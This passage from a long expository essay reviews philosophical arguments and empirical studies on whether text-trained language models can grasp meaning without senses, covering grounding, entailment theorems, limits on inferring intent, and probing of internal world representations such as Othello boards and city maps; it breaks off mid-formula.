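To find a thinker that has never sensed anything, one has to imagine it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, does so in order to refute a common argument, which runs as follows:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He starts with the "floating man" thought experiment of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which God creates a man fully formed in midair, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. The man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might think only about arithmetic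 and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One reason would be that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and says current research on mathematical thought does not support it. He rejects several other possible reasons in a similar way, including the view that all thinking involves the body. He admits that these arguments are quick and far from conclusive.

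Chalmers says a pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and its own existence, but he accepts that it couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing". With "red", it would be like Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows the science of color but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns something about red when she comes out.

Chalmers then gives the pure thinker the ability to read and write. After reading sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could think about Obama, as people can think about strangers they read about in the newspaper. It would also understand "red" better than before, since it could use the word knowledgeably, but still not as well as someone who has seen red.

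This is a good reply to the claim that thought without senses is impossible. It has less force against Harnad or Bisk and colleagues, who are discussing how a learner comes to understand words. The floating man is created fully formed, and Chalmers stipulates that his reader and writer already understands language. A being without senses could conceivably have the concept "two" even if no amount of text could teach it that concept. Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses does not prove that language models don't think or understand.

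### Whether pictures help

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if models with and without grounding represent words in the same way, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to those representations. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in four models available in 2023. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned to predict text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The models had gone through post-training, so none was text-only in the strict sense.

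Xu and colleagues compared the models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 features with existing ratings by people. Seven features were not directly sensory, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, including how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words identically.

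Agreement was weaker for the senses and generally weakest for actions. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for non-sensory features (four models on seven features), they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

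Image training went with larger gains in agreement with people's ratings on features more closely related to vision. For each feature, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for vision. This link was strong for how easy a thing is to imagine (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01). The strength of the link accounted for 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

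But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Some of their other results suggest that pictures don't fully explain GPT-4's improvement. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another, by 2.79 standard deviations. For GPT-4 the gap was only 0.05, even though photographs don't convey flavor. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text without images, performed about as well as GPT-4.

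Xu and colleagues first asked the model to rate how much it experienced things through the senses or the body. It kept responding that it had no body, so they asked about human beings instead. A good answer about flowers therefore shows knowledge of how people experience them, but not that the model has experienced them itself.

Training on ratings can also improve a model's answers without adding a sense. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports further training of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. The similarity between the model's overall arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Training on questions and answers about the senses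 helped much less. The original model may have had much of the relevant knowledge without being able to express it on a rating scale, but the ratings also gave it new information from people who can smell and touch.

Models still use what they know differently from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. Someone who hears "art" might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. No model's pattern of answers had an average correlation above 0.38 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. When the models rated how strongly words relate to color, emotion and so on, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people.

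Processing images didn't close the gap, and larger models did no better at listing properties. Post-training seems to be part of the cause, since models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people. The contrast between rating and listing also resembles how the blind participants treated fruit. They could name the colors but ignored them when sorting, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know what "banana" means.

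### Counting mugs

Even leading models make mistakes about pictures that a child might not make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each for only 86 percent of the sets.

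Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). These figures need careful interpretation because 58 percent of the questions came with an image, and Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, sorted the mistakes by cause. A second model attributed 72 percent to visual perception, but people only spot-checked the labels.

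Harnad could point out that these are failures to connect words with the things in front of the system, which T3 requires a machine to do as well as a person can. But most of the mistakes don't look like ignorance of what the words mean. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A model that reports five mugs instead of four was presumably counting mugs. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

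The variants provide better evidence. A model that didn't understand "steam" should fail all the questions about steam. But in most sets where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing another.

Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, from low to high increased its score for consistent answers from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks. One plausible explanation is that the model never extracts some details from the image, so further reasoning can't recover them. If so, the weak result on vision tasks doesn't show that the model lacks the meanings of words, since a person without their glasses also misses visual details but still knows what a mug is.

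Other tests make it harder to tell why models fail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of models' failures to visual perception and 41 percent to inferring what a picture only implies. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), several models answered that a person in a picture was looking at the viewer because the head faced forward, although the eyes were turned to the left. According to the paper, a wrong answer does not by itself show that perception was the cause. The models might have detected the eyes but given them too little weight.

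Machine vision is not always worse than human vision. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments about scenes in which something moves. On its questions about distance thresholds, GPT-6 Astra got 86 percent right and people got 71 percent, though the two answered different subsets of the questions. It is more natural to say that both know the word "near" and GPT-6 Astra is better at judging distances than to say that it understands the word better, as we would have to if such scores measured understanding.

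## How much of a speaker's meaning the text determines

A reader who finds "Can you pass me the red mug?" on its own in a transcript can't tell whether the speaker was making a request or asking about someone's ability. Bender and Koller expect this uncertainty to remain however many transcripts a learner reads, because they think text contains too little evidence of what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill would expect text to reveal a lot about how sentences relate to one another, such as which follow from which. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, "mug" refers to mugs whatever the speaker wanted, so they can accept almost any answer about how much text reveals of a speaker's intent. If Bisk and colleagues are right that writers leave out what their readers can see for themselves, text should be least informative where speakers rely on their surroundings.

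Since 2021, researchers have studied versions of these predictions through theorems and experiments. The results suggest that text is better evidence of which expressions are equivalent or follow from one another than of what a speaker meant on a particular occasion.

### Learning from equations

Bender and Koller conceded that the unit tests in computer code might teach a learner something about meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could get from such tests. They imagine a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer. The learner must produce a description of an expression after asking finitely many questions about it. Anyone with two such descriptions must then be able to tell, without further questions, whether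 the expressions have the same value in each context where both make sense.

The learner can always work out which expressions are equal if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. In a language of sums, for example, 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and gets a yes-or-no answer on whether each one equals 2 + 6. It stops at the first yes, which is for "8", and records that string's place in the order. It records the same place for 4 + 4 but a different one for 3 + 4, so comparing the recorded places shows which sums are equal. The method is far too slow for long expressions, but it proves that the task is possible. It doesn't connect the numbers to anything outside the language, such as the fact that a spider has 8 legs.

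This method fails once the language has variables. In the program `x = 2; x + 6`, the expression `x + 6` has the value 8, but in `x = 5; x + 6` it has the value 11, and no single number can represent both. A better learner could still succeed by working out how assignment works, so Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages that no algorithm can handle. The programs in each language compare some number *n* with a fixed number *M*, which may be infinite and whose value never appears in the code. The learner has to determine when "*n* is less than *M*" is true. It can test 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and get a yes each time, but it has to stop somewhere. If it stops there, it can't tell whether *M* is infinite or 1,000,001.

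The impossibility result holds, but a learner that stopped at a million would answer correctly for every number up to a million. It fails only because the definition allows no mistakes. A person who could ask only the same questions would fail too, despite being able to see and handle things. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they suspect English is harder to learn this way than their programs are.

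In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tried this with real networks. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on about 819 million lines of logic, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", where T stands for true and F for false. The lines did not include direct statements that a formula was true. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal states, to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. When they changed the rules so that "not T" in one part of a formula could reverse the value of a T elsewhere, accuracy fell to 79.9 percent. The model still learned much of the meaning, though dependence on context made it harder to learn.

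The high score also depended on lines that Wu and colleagues added to the training text, each equating a formula with itself. When the text contained only equations between two different formulas, the probe did no better than chance. People seldom write sentences like "a mug is a mug", so ordinary text may lack some of the evidence that made this artificial language learnable.

Wu and colleagues also tested English sentences in which swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. If a man speaks Lao, he speaks the official language of Laos. But a woman who wants to meet her neighbor Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if she doesn't know that they are the same person. Probes of GPT-2 and BERT scored about 50 percent on sentences that combined the two cases. This is weak evidence about current systems, because those models date from 2018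 and 2019 and a failed probe may only mean that the information is stored in a form the probe can't read.

### What people don't bother to say

Ordinary text contains few equations, but what writers leave out might also be evidence of meaning. After writing "I have two cats", hardly anyone adds "I have a cat", though they might add "One is orange". The first sentence entails "I have a cat", meaning that "I have a cat" is true whenever the first sentence is, so adding it would tell the reader nothing new. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner could work out from such omissions which sentences entail which.

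They assume speakers who prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less effort, and who gain nothing by telling the listener something twice. For such speakers, a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when

$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\,\text{end})}.$$

Here $p(x\,y)$ is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and $p(x\,\text{end})$ is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The right-hand side shows how often people repeat *y* immediately after saying it, when the repetition adds nothing.

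Suppose writers stop after "I have two cats" 10 percent of the time and continue with "I have a cat" 0.1 percent of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.01. If writers who begin with "I have a cat" also stop there 10 percent of the time and repeat it 0.1 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.01 too, which indicates entailment. If "One is orange" follows "I have two cats" 2 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.2. People repeat "One is orange" much less often than that, so there is no entailment.

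Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting these probabilities by counting would take about 10<sup>10</sup> training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, for sentences of four words, and about 10<sup>17</sup> for sentences of ten words. A neural network generalizes, so it might need far fewer. But the equation depends on how likely people are to say the same sentence twice in a row. They hardly ever do, so training barely penalizes a model for getting this probability wrong. Merrill and colleagues later corrected the theorem, because the equation can hold when *y* nearly contradicts *x*.

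A learner that knew every entailment could not work out from them what the words refer to, because we can reinterpret "coconut" to mean certain pebbles without changing any entailment.

### Not an orange, a lemon

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the rule on real models, including GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It used several collections of sentence pairs in which people had labelled whether one sentence entailed the other. The models' probabilities distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance, and on these collections, models that predicted text better usually distinguished them more accurately. But the best rule was the reverse of the theorem's. The models tended to make entailed sentences more likely to follow, whereas the theorem predicted they would be less likely. Pairs that depended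 on "and" or "or" followed the original rule, as did most pairs that depended on numbers.

The probable reason is that people state the obvious more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24 percent of the sentences they checked from Wikipedia and 1.88 percent of those from a collection of news articles. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. About 44 percent of the examples were repetitions, and another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. In one restaurant review, a customer complained about the lemon in a beer, then added for emphasis that the lemon was not an orange.

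One possible explanation is that people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues tried a version of the rule that allows for this, but it still worked better in reverse. They think a more promising cause is that people explain their claims. Once a reviewer has described oysters as watery and too salty, readers can easily take in the conclusion that the oysters were disappointing. This doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The models may also contribute to the result, since networks of this type tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate how often people repeat themselves.

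The reversal gives some support to each side of the dispute with Bender and Koller. The models had picked up information about entailment from text, but a person who had only their probabilities and a respectable theory of conversation would have drawn the wrong conclusions from them. Merrill and colleagues found the right direction with the help of labelled pairs, which Bender and Koller count as more than form. A few labelled pairs would probably have been enough to choose between the two directions, so this is a good example of how much a little information beyond form can help a learner.

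### When the wording gives the intent away

A sentence can have clear entailments and still leave open what the speaker wants. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) gives an optimistic account of how a text-only model could handle intent. Jiang assumes that each message expresses one definite intention. The message's ambiguity, ε, is the probability, given only the message, of any intention other than the one it was written to express. An ideal model trained on unlimited text would then give any reply a probability within ε of the one it would give if it knew the intention. If "Please close the window" leaves a 2 percent chance that the writer meant something else, no reply's probability is off by more than 0.02.

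People's intentions influenced both the messages and the text that followed, so a model that predicts the continuation accurately has to reflect those intentions indirectly, and it doesn't need a list of them to do so.

Jiang also argues that several messages with the same intention are clearer than one, and that their ambiguities multiply, so that two messages with an ambiguity of 0.1 would together have an ambiguity of 0.01. This is roughly right for messages that are already clear, but it fails in other cases. Suppose "Can you pass the mug?" is equally likely to be a request or a question about ability, and so is "Are you able to pass it?" A reader who sees both still can't tell which is meant, because more text helps only if it favors one of the remaining possibilities.

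Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach a related conclusion about a model's internal states. They imagine that hidden concepts *c*, such as a topic or an emotion, give rise to a text *x*. Under several technical conditions, the vector that next-word prediction produces for *x* is approximately

$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c_i\mid x)]_i+b.$$

The brackets contain a list of the log probabilities of every possible combination of concepts, given the text. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. The model's vector therefore mixes what the text reveals about the concepts, and a probe may be able to separate them, given examples in which the concepts are known. But the approximation holds only when the text nearly determines the concepts, and Liu and colleagues say that a speaker's intent and tone may not show in the words at all.

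Both results therefore depend on how much the wording leaves open. Jiang argues that a useful language must keep misunderstandings rare. People in conversation keep them rare, but they have more information than the wording alone.

### A cap on guessing the intent

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often someone who has only the utterance could recover what the speaker meant. They call the intended meaning $M$, the utterance $U$ and the context $C$. They measure uncertainty by its entropy, $H$, in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four has 2 bits. The uncertainty about meaning that remains after the utterance has two parts:

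$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

$H(M\mid U,C)$ is the uncertainty about the speaker's meaning that remains when a listener knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this is small, because people usually understand one another. $I(M;C\mid U)$ is the uncertainty that the context removes once the listener has the utterance.

Suppose a speaker's words always leave four intents equally likely. Someone who says "It's cold in here", for example, may want the window shut, the heating on or a sweater, or may just be grumbling. The uncertainty about intent given the words, $H(M\mid U)$, is then 2 bits. If anyone in the room can always tell which intent the speaker has, $H(M\mid U,C)$ is zero and the context supplies both bits. If being in the room only narrows the choice to two equally likely intents, the context supplies 1 bit and 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

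The cap comes from a standard result in information theory called Fano's inequality. If *p* is the probability of guessing the intent correctly and $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of possible intents, then

$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)}.$$

$H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Because *p* appears on both sides of the inequality, one has to search for the largest value that satisfies it. With nine intents, the denominator is $\log_2 8$, or 3, and the largest *p* is about 0.65. To check this, $H_2(p)$ is then about 0.94, and $1-(2-0.94)/3$ is about 0.65.

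In this example, however, the best guess is right only 25 percent of the time, because four intents are equally likely. The cap is 65 percent because it depends on the amount of uncertainty but not on how it is distributed. The uncertainty would also be 2 bits if one intent had a probability of 0.65 and the other eight had about 0.04 each, and then always guessing the most likely intent would reach the cap. So the cap is always valid, but it can be far higher than the best achievable accuracy.

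The result applies to anything a program could calculate from the utterance, including the internal states of a model with unlimited training data, because no calculation can add information about the speaker that the utterance doesn't contain. Cheng and Cotterell also prove a version for meanings that vary continuously, such as colors, where a guess counts as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the true meaning.

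### Dropped pronouns and "darkish red"

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on small artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each named one meaning, while the other five could be decoded only with the context. Networks given only the symbols stayed below the cap, however often those five appeared.

Cheng and Cotterell then turned to Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. After dinner, someone can ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and leave out "you". The researchers took 904,996 utterances from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped, and treated the intended pronoun as the meaning. The cap was about 0.93. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if it is spoken and otherwise guesses "I", scored 0.85. They also used a sample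 of 50,000 sentences to train probes on six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the probes did little better than the baseline.

The gap between 0.85 and 0.93 looks small because 79.7 percent of the utterances contain their pronoun. If the baseline gets all of those right, it gets only about a quarter of the others right, while the cap would allow about two thirds. Cheng and Cotterell also calculated the cap from the pronoun alone, counting thirteen forms (twelve pronouns and omission), whereas the models were given the whole sentence. The other words may give further clues, so a cap based on the whole sentence could be higher than 0.93. The poor results may therefore reflect the limits of these fairly small models, or of the probes, as well as what Mandarin speakers leave unsaid.

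Three of the six models had learned from images as well as text but had no clear advantage. This is unsurprising, because none of them saw the television scene. A model may have learned from millions of photographs what people at dinner look like, but those photographs don't show who is speaking to whom at the table in this scene.

The color test used a game in which two people see the same three color chips and one describes a target chip for the other to pick. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked correctly. The models received only the message, such as "Darkish red", and a probe had to estimate the target's color. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target, in a space where each of three color dimensions ran from 0 to 1. All the models scored below the cap of 0.70. The human listeners had an easier task because they could see the chips and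 only had to choose one.

This cap is also an estimate. The messages were too varied to count, so Cheng and Cotterell trained a classifier on the models' internal states and measured how uncertain it remained about the color. If the classifier missed information that was in the messages, the true cap is higher. But the test shows why people can be vague. "Darkish red" covers a large range of colors, but it is enough to identify the right chip if the other two are green.

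### One utterance and a whole library

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on form without context learn "provably impoverished" representations of intended meaning. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because they define context as everything apart from the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally reads. If a friend writes "I've got some mints and things in my bag" and the reply is "Have chewing gum?", the friend's message gives a text-only model good evidence that the missing pronoun is "you".

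Earlier lines of dialogue can add a lot of information. *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025) describes a program that identifies which character in the sitcom *Friends* spoke a given line. It was right 27.11 percent of the time when it had only the line itself, and over 70 percent when it also had the five lines before. Knowing who is speaking often helps a reader work out what the speaker wants, though the two tasks are different, and both can look impossible from a single line. Training text also contains descriptions of context, as when a novel mentions an open window before a character complains of the cold.

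The theorem also concerns a guess about a single utterance, not what a large collection of utterances can teach about a language. A native speaker of Mandarin who finds "Have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper is subject to the same cap as a language model, even though she knows Mandarin. In Bender and Koller's terms, she may know every intent that the sentence can express and still be unable to tell which one the writer had.

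Cheng and Cotterell apply the theorem to learning by arguing that one cannot learn what one cannot represent. This is true of the intent behind an isolated utterance. But someone learning a language needs to learn which intents a sentence can express and which circumstances favor each of them, and the theorem doesn't limit that. The theorem also doesn't support Bender and Koller's premise that nobody can learn the relation between words and intents from words alone, because its limit applies even to a listener who already knows that relation perfectly. The experiments don't support the premise either, because their probes were trained on utterances paired with the correct meanings.

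The theorem better supports Bisk and colleagues. Even a listener who knows the language perfectly often needs access to the surroundings to understand what people mean. The theorem doesn't cover a listener who can ask a clarifying question, because Cheng and Cotterell analyze only one-way messages.

### Adding the context in stages

How serious the limit is for a text-only chatbot depends on where the missing information is. Let $D$ be the earlier conversation and $S$ the rest of the context, such as the room and the people in it. The contribution of the context then divides into

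$$I(M;C\mid U)=I(M;D\mid U)+I(M;S\mid U,D).$$

A text-only chatbot can use the information measured by the first term on the right, but it can use the rest only if somebody describes the scene. Cheng and Cotterell did not measure the two terms separately, and the proportions probably differ between, say, email and conversation in a kitchen.

To measure how much of a speaker's meaning the text determines, researchers could record conversations and ask the speakers soon afterwards what they had meant. Other people and models would then guess the intent from the utterance alone, then with the transcript, and finally with video. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), a benchmark for systems that take in more than text, already sorts its questions by the kind of context needed to resolve them: the current scene, an earlier event, the previous dialogue, the identity of a speaker or someone's emotional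 state.

People need to do the task under the same conditions as the models, because a model may have the context and fail to use it. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) reports that models given an image made more mistakes about indirect requests when the wording contained fewer clues. They took some requests literally and read hidden requests into some plain remarks. If people who read only the transcript do no better than a text-only model, the missing context probably explains the model's errors. If people do much better, the model has failed to learn or use something in the transcript.

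Testing whether text can teach the relation between words and intents requires a different experiment. Researchers could give a text-only model "It's cold in here" without any context and measure the probability it assigns to each possible intent. They would then compare these probabilities with how often speakers have each intent, and check whether the probabilities change correctly when the text mentions an open window or a broken heater. A model that did well would have learned much of the relation, even though it couldn't tell what a particular speaker meant. The hardest cases should be situations that nobody has written about because they are too new or too ordinary.

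## Whether text-trained models represent the world the text describes

A model can learn to complete "Paris is north of" with "Marseille" in at least two ways. It could store many phrases about French cities, or it could arrange the cities internally in a way that matches a map. Both would usually give the right answer, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states to tell which it uses. Most experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. They are outdated as a guide to what models can do, but they are still useful here because many of those models were trained only on text, unlike the leading systems of 2026.

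### Reading a network's internal states

Suppose we want to know whether a model has information about latitude. We give it the names of several thousand cities, and record the vector $h$ that one layer of the network computes for each name. Using most of the cities, we fit a very simple probe:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

We choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat y$ is as close as possible to each city's true latitude, then test the probe on the cities we left out. If its predictions are accurate, the vectors contain latitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

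But a large probe trained on many examples can learn a task that the network never learned. Researchers therefore keep probes small and also train them on the activations of an untrained network or on scrambled labels. If a probe does nearly as well in these controls, its score on the trained model is little evidence of what that model learned.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Similarly, an analyst could work out which days were rainy from a supermarket's umbrella sales, even if nobody at the supermarket ever did. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained neural networks to judge pairs of sentences in a task where the tense of the verb made no difference to the right answer, and found that probes could still read the tense from the networks' states.

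To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal state so that the probe gives a different reading. They then let the network continue and check whether its output changes accordingly.

### Colors and directions

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for color words in BERT and similar text-only models with how the colors look to people. They used CIELAB, a color space in which the distance between two points roughly matches how different two colors appear. Teal, for example, is close to turquoise and far from orange. The word vectors had a partly similar arrangement, with a better match for warm colors than for cool ones. The match also depended on how people use the words, including how often a color word appears in set phrases.

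Julian Michael's octopus learned underwater how the color words relate to one another, then needed only a few examples on land. The BERT result supports the first step. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something like the second on GPT-2 and GPT-3. For directions, they wrote a small grid of zeros containing a single 1, followed by a word such as "left". For colors, they gave the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows, followed by the color's name. After a few dozen examples at most, the model had to name new cases, including some directions and colors missing from the examples. The smaller models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 got many of these right.

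GPT-3 could have memorized color codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole space. For example, they turned every direction by the same angle, so that "left" might go with a 1 at the top of the grid. GPT-3 still did fairly well when the relations between the words stayed the same, but it did much worse when they assigned words to positions at random. This is good evidence that the model used the structure of the whole set of words. However, the grids and color codes were text, so the experiment didn't show that GPT-3 could recognize a color or find the left side of a room.

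### A board behind the moves

The best evidence that a network can use such a representation comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Only moves that trap at least one disc are legal, so a player has to know where all the discs are to tell which moves are legal.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study in which they trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or pictures of the board, and the network learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. It hadn't simply memorized games, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening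 moves made almost as few mistakes in those games.

They then trained a probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent when they trained it on an untrained network. This probe was itself a small neural network, and a simple weighted sum did much worse, so the probe may have worked out part of the board itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a weighted sum succeeds if it labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. These labels suit a network that has to predict both players' moves in turn.

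Li and colleagues also altered the network's state until the probe read one disc as having the other color, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, and so could not have appeared in training. The network was therefore using its internal board to predict moves.

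Othello is an unusually favorable case, though, because the record of a legal game is complete and accurate, and the moves determine the position of every disc. Ordinary text doesn't fully specify the situation it describes, and it can contain lies or leave out things that seem obvious.

### Cities, dates and taxi routes

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether language models represent where places are. They gave Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.46 for places within New York City. For the dates when historical figures died, they scored about 0.84.

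A probe can score well on world places even if the model records only which country each place is in. It can learn that French places are near 47 degrees north, for example, and locate Lyon to within a few hundred miles. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained the probe without any places from a given country. Accuracy on those places fell but stayed better than chance, and the probe tended to put them in roughly the right position relative to other places, though not at the right coordinates. The model seems to have learned some geography beyond which country each place is in.

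People's mental maps have similar flaws. Reno is farther west than San Diego, but most Americans in a well-known psychology experiment thought the opposite, because California is mostly west of Nevada.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found worse problems in 2024 in models trained on taxi routes through New York. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the streets. They chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their internal states.

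Two taxi routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations, because how the taxi got there no longer matters. The models often treated such routes differently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by one model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets at impossible angles. These flaws also affected performance. A model trained on shortest routes completed nearly all of its trips, but only about two thirds when the researchers forced the taxi into an unplanned turn at 1 percent of the steps.

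Models trained on random routes through the city handled detours much better than models trained on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on games between good players did not. Good players avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid pointless turns, so records of their choices omit much of what a learner would need to work out the rules.

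In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that accurately predicted planets' positions in simulated solar systems. When they trained it further to give the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Good predictions on familiar cases and a probe that can read the current position are therefore both weak evidence that a model has a coherent map. The inconsistencies show up only in situations outside the training data.

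### Programs with their inputs and outputs

Bender and Koller thought it was absurd to expect a model to run Java programs if it had seen only the code. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a simpler version of this task. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a small grid, with instructions such as "move" and "turn right". Each program followed several examples of the grid before and after the program ran. Given such examples for a new task, the model wrote a program that produced the correct final grids about 92 percent of the time.

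The training text left out the robot's states between the start and end of a program. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "move, turn right, move". The text doesn't mention that after the second instruction, the robot is one square farther north and faces east. A probe could still read such intermediate states from the model, and its accuracy improved as training went on.

The probe might have learned to run the programs itself, using model states that only recorded the list of instructions. To rule this out, Jin and Rinard invented a second language with the same words but different meanings, in which "turn right" might turn the robot left. They then trained a new probe to read from the model the states that the programs would produce under these rules. If the probe were running the programs itself, it should learn either set of rules about equally well. It did worse with the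 invented rules, so the model's states must have contained something about what the original instructions do.

Jin and Rinard's experiment does not meet the conditions of the Java test, because every program came with several inputs and outputs, much like the unit tests that Bender and Koller had conceded might teach a model something. It does show that a model can learn what each instruction does from text that gives only the combined result of a whole program. Since real code contains many unit tests, training on GitHub is probably closer to Jin and Rinard's experiment than to the one Bender and Koller imagined.

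### Photographs without captions

In Bender and Koller's other test, a model gets a large amount of text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match them using only the similarities within each collection. Roads and Love had shown that the correct matching tends to score well, but Schnaus and colleagues tried to find it, which is harder.

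Let $d^{\text{img}}_{ij}$ be the distance between image categories $i$ and $j$ in a vision model, and $d^{\text{txt}}_{kl}$ the distance between words $k$ and $l$ in a language model. A matching $\pi$ assigns a word to each category. The method looks for the matching that makes

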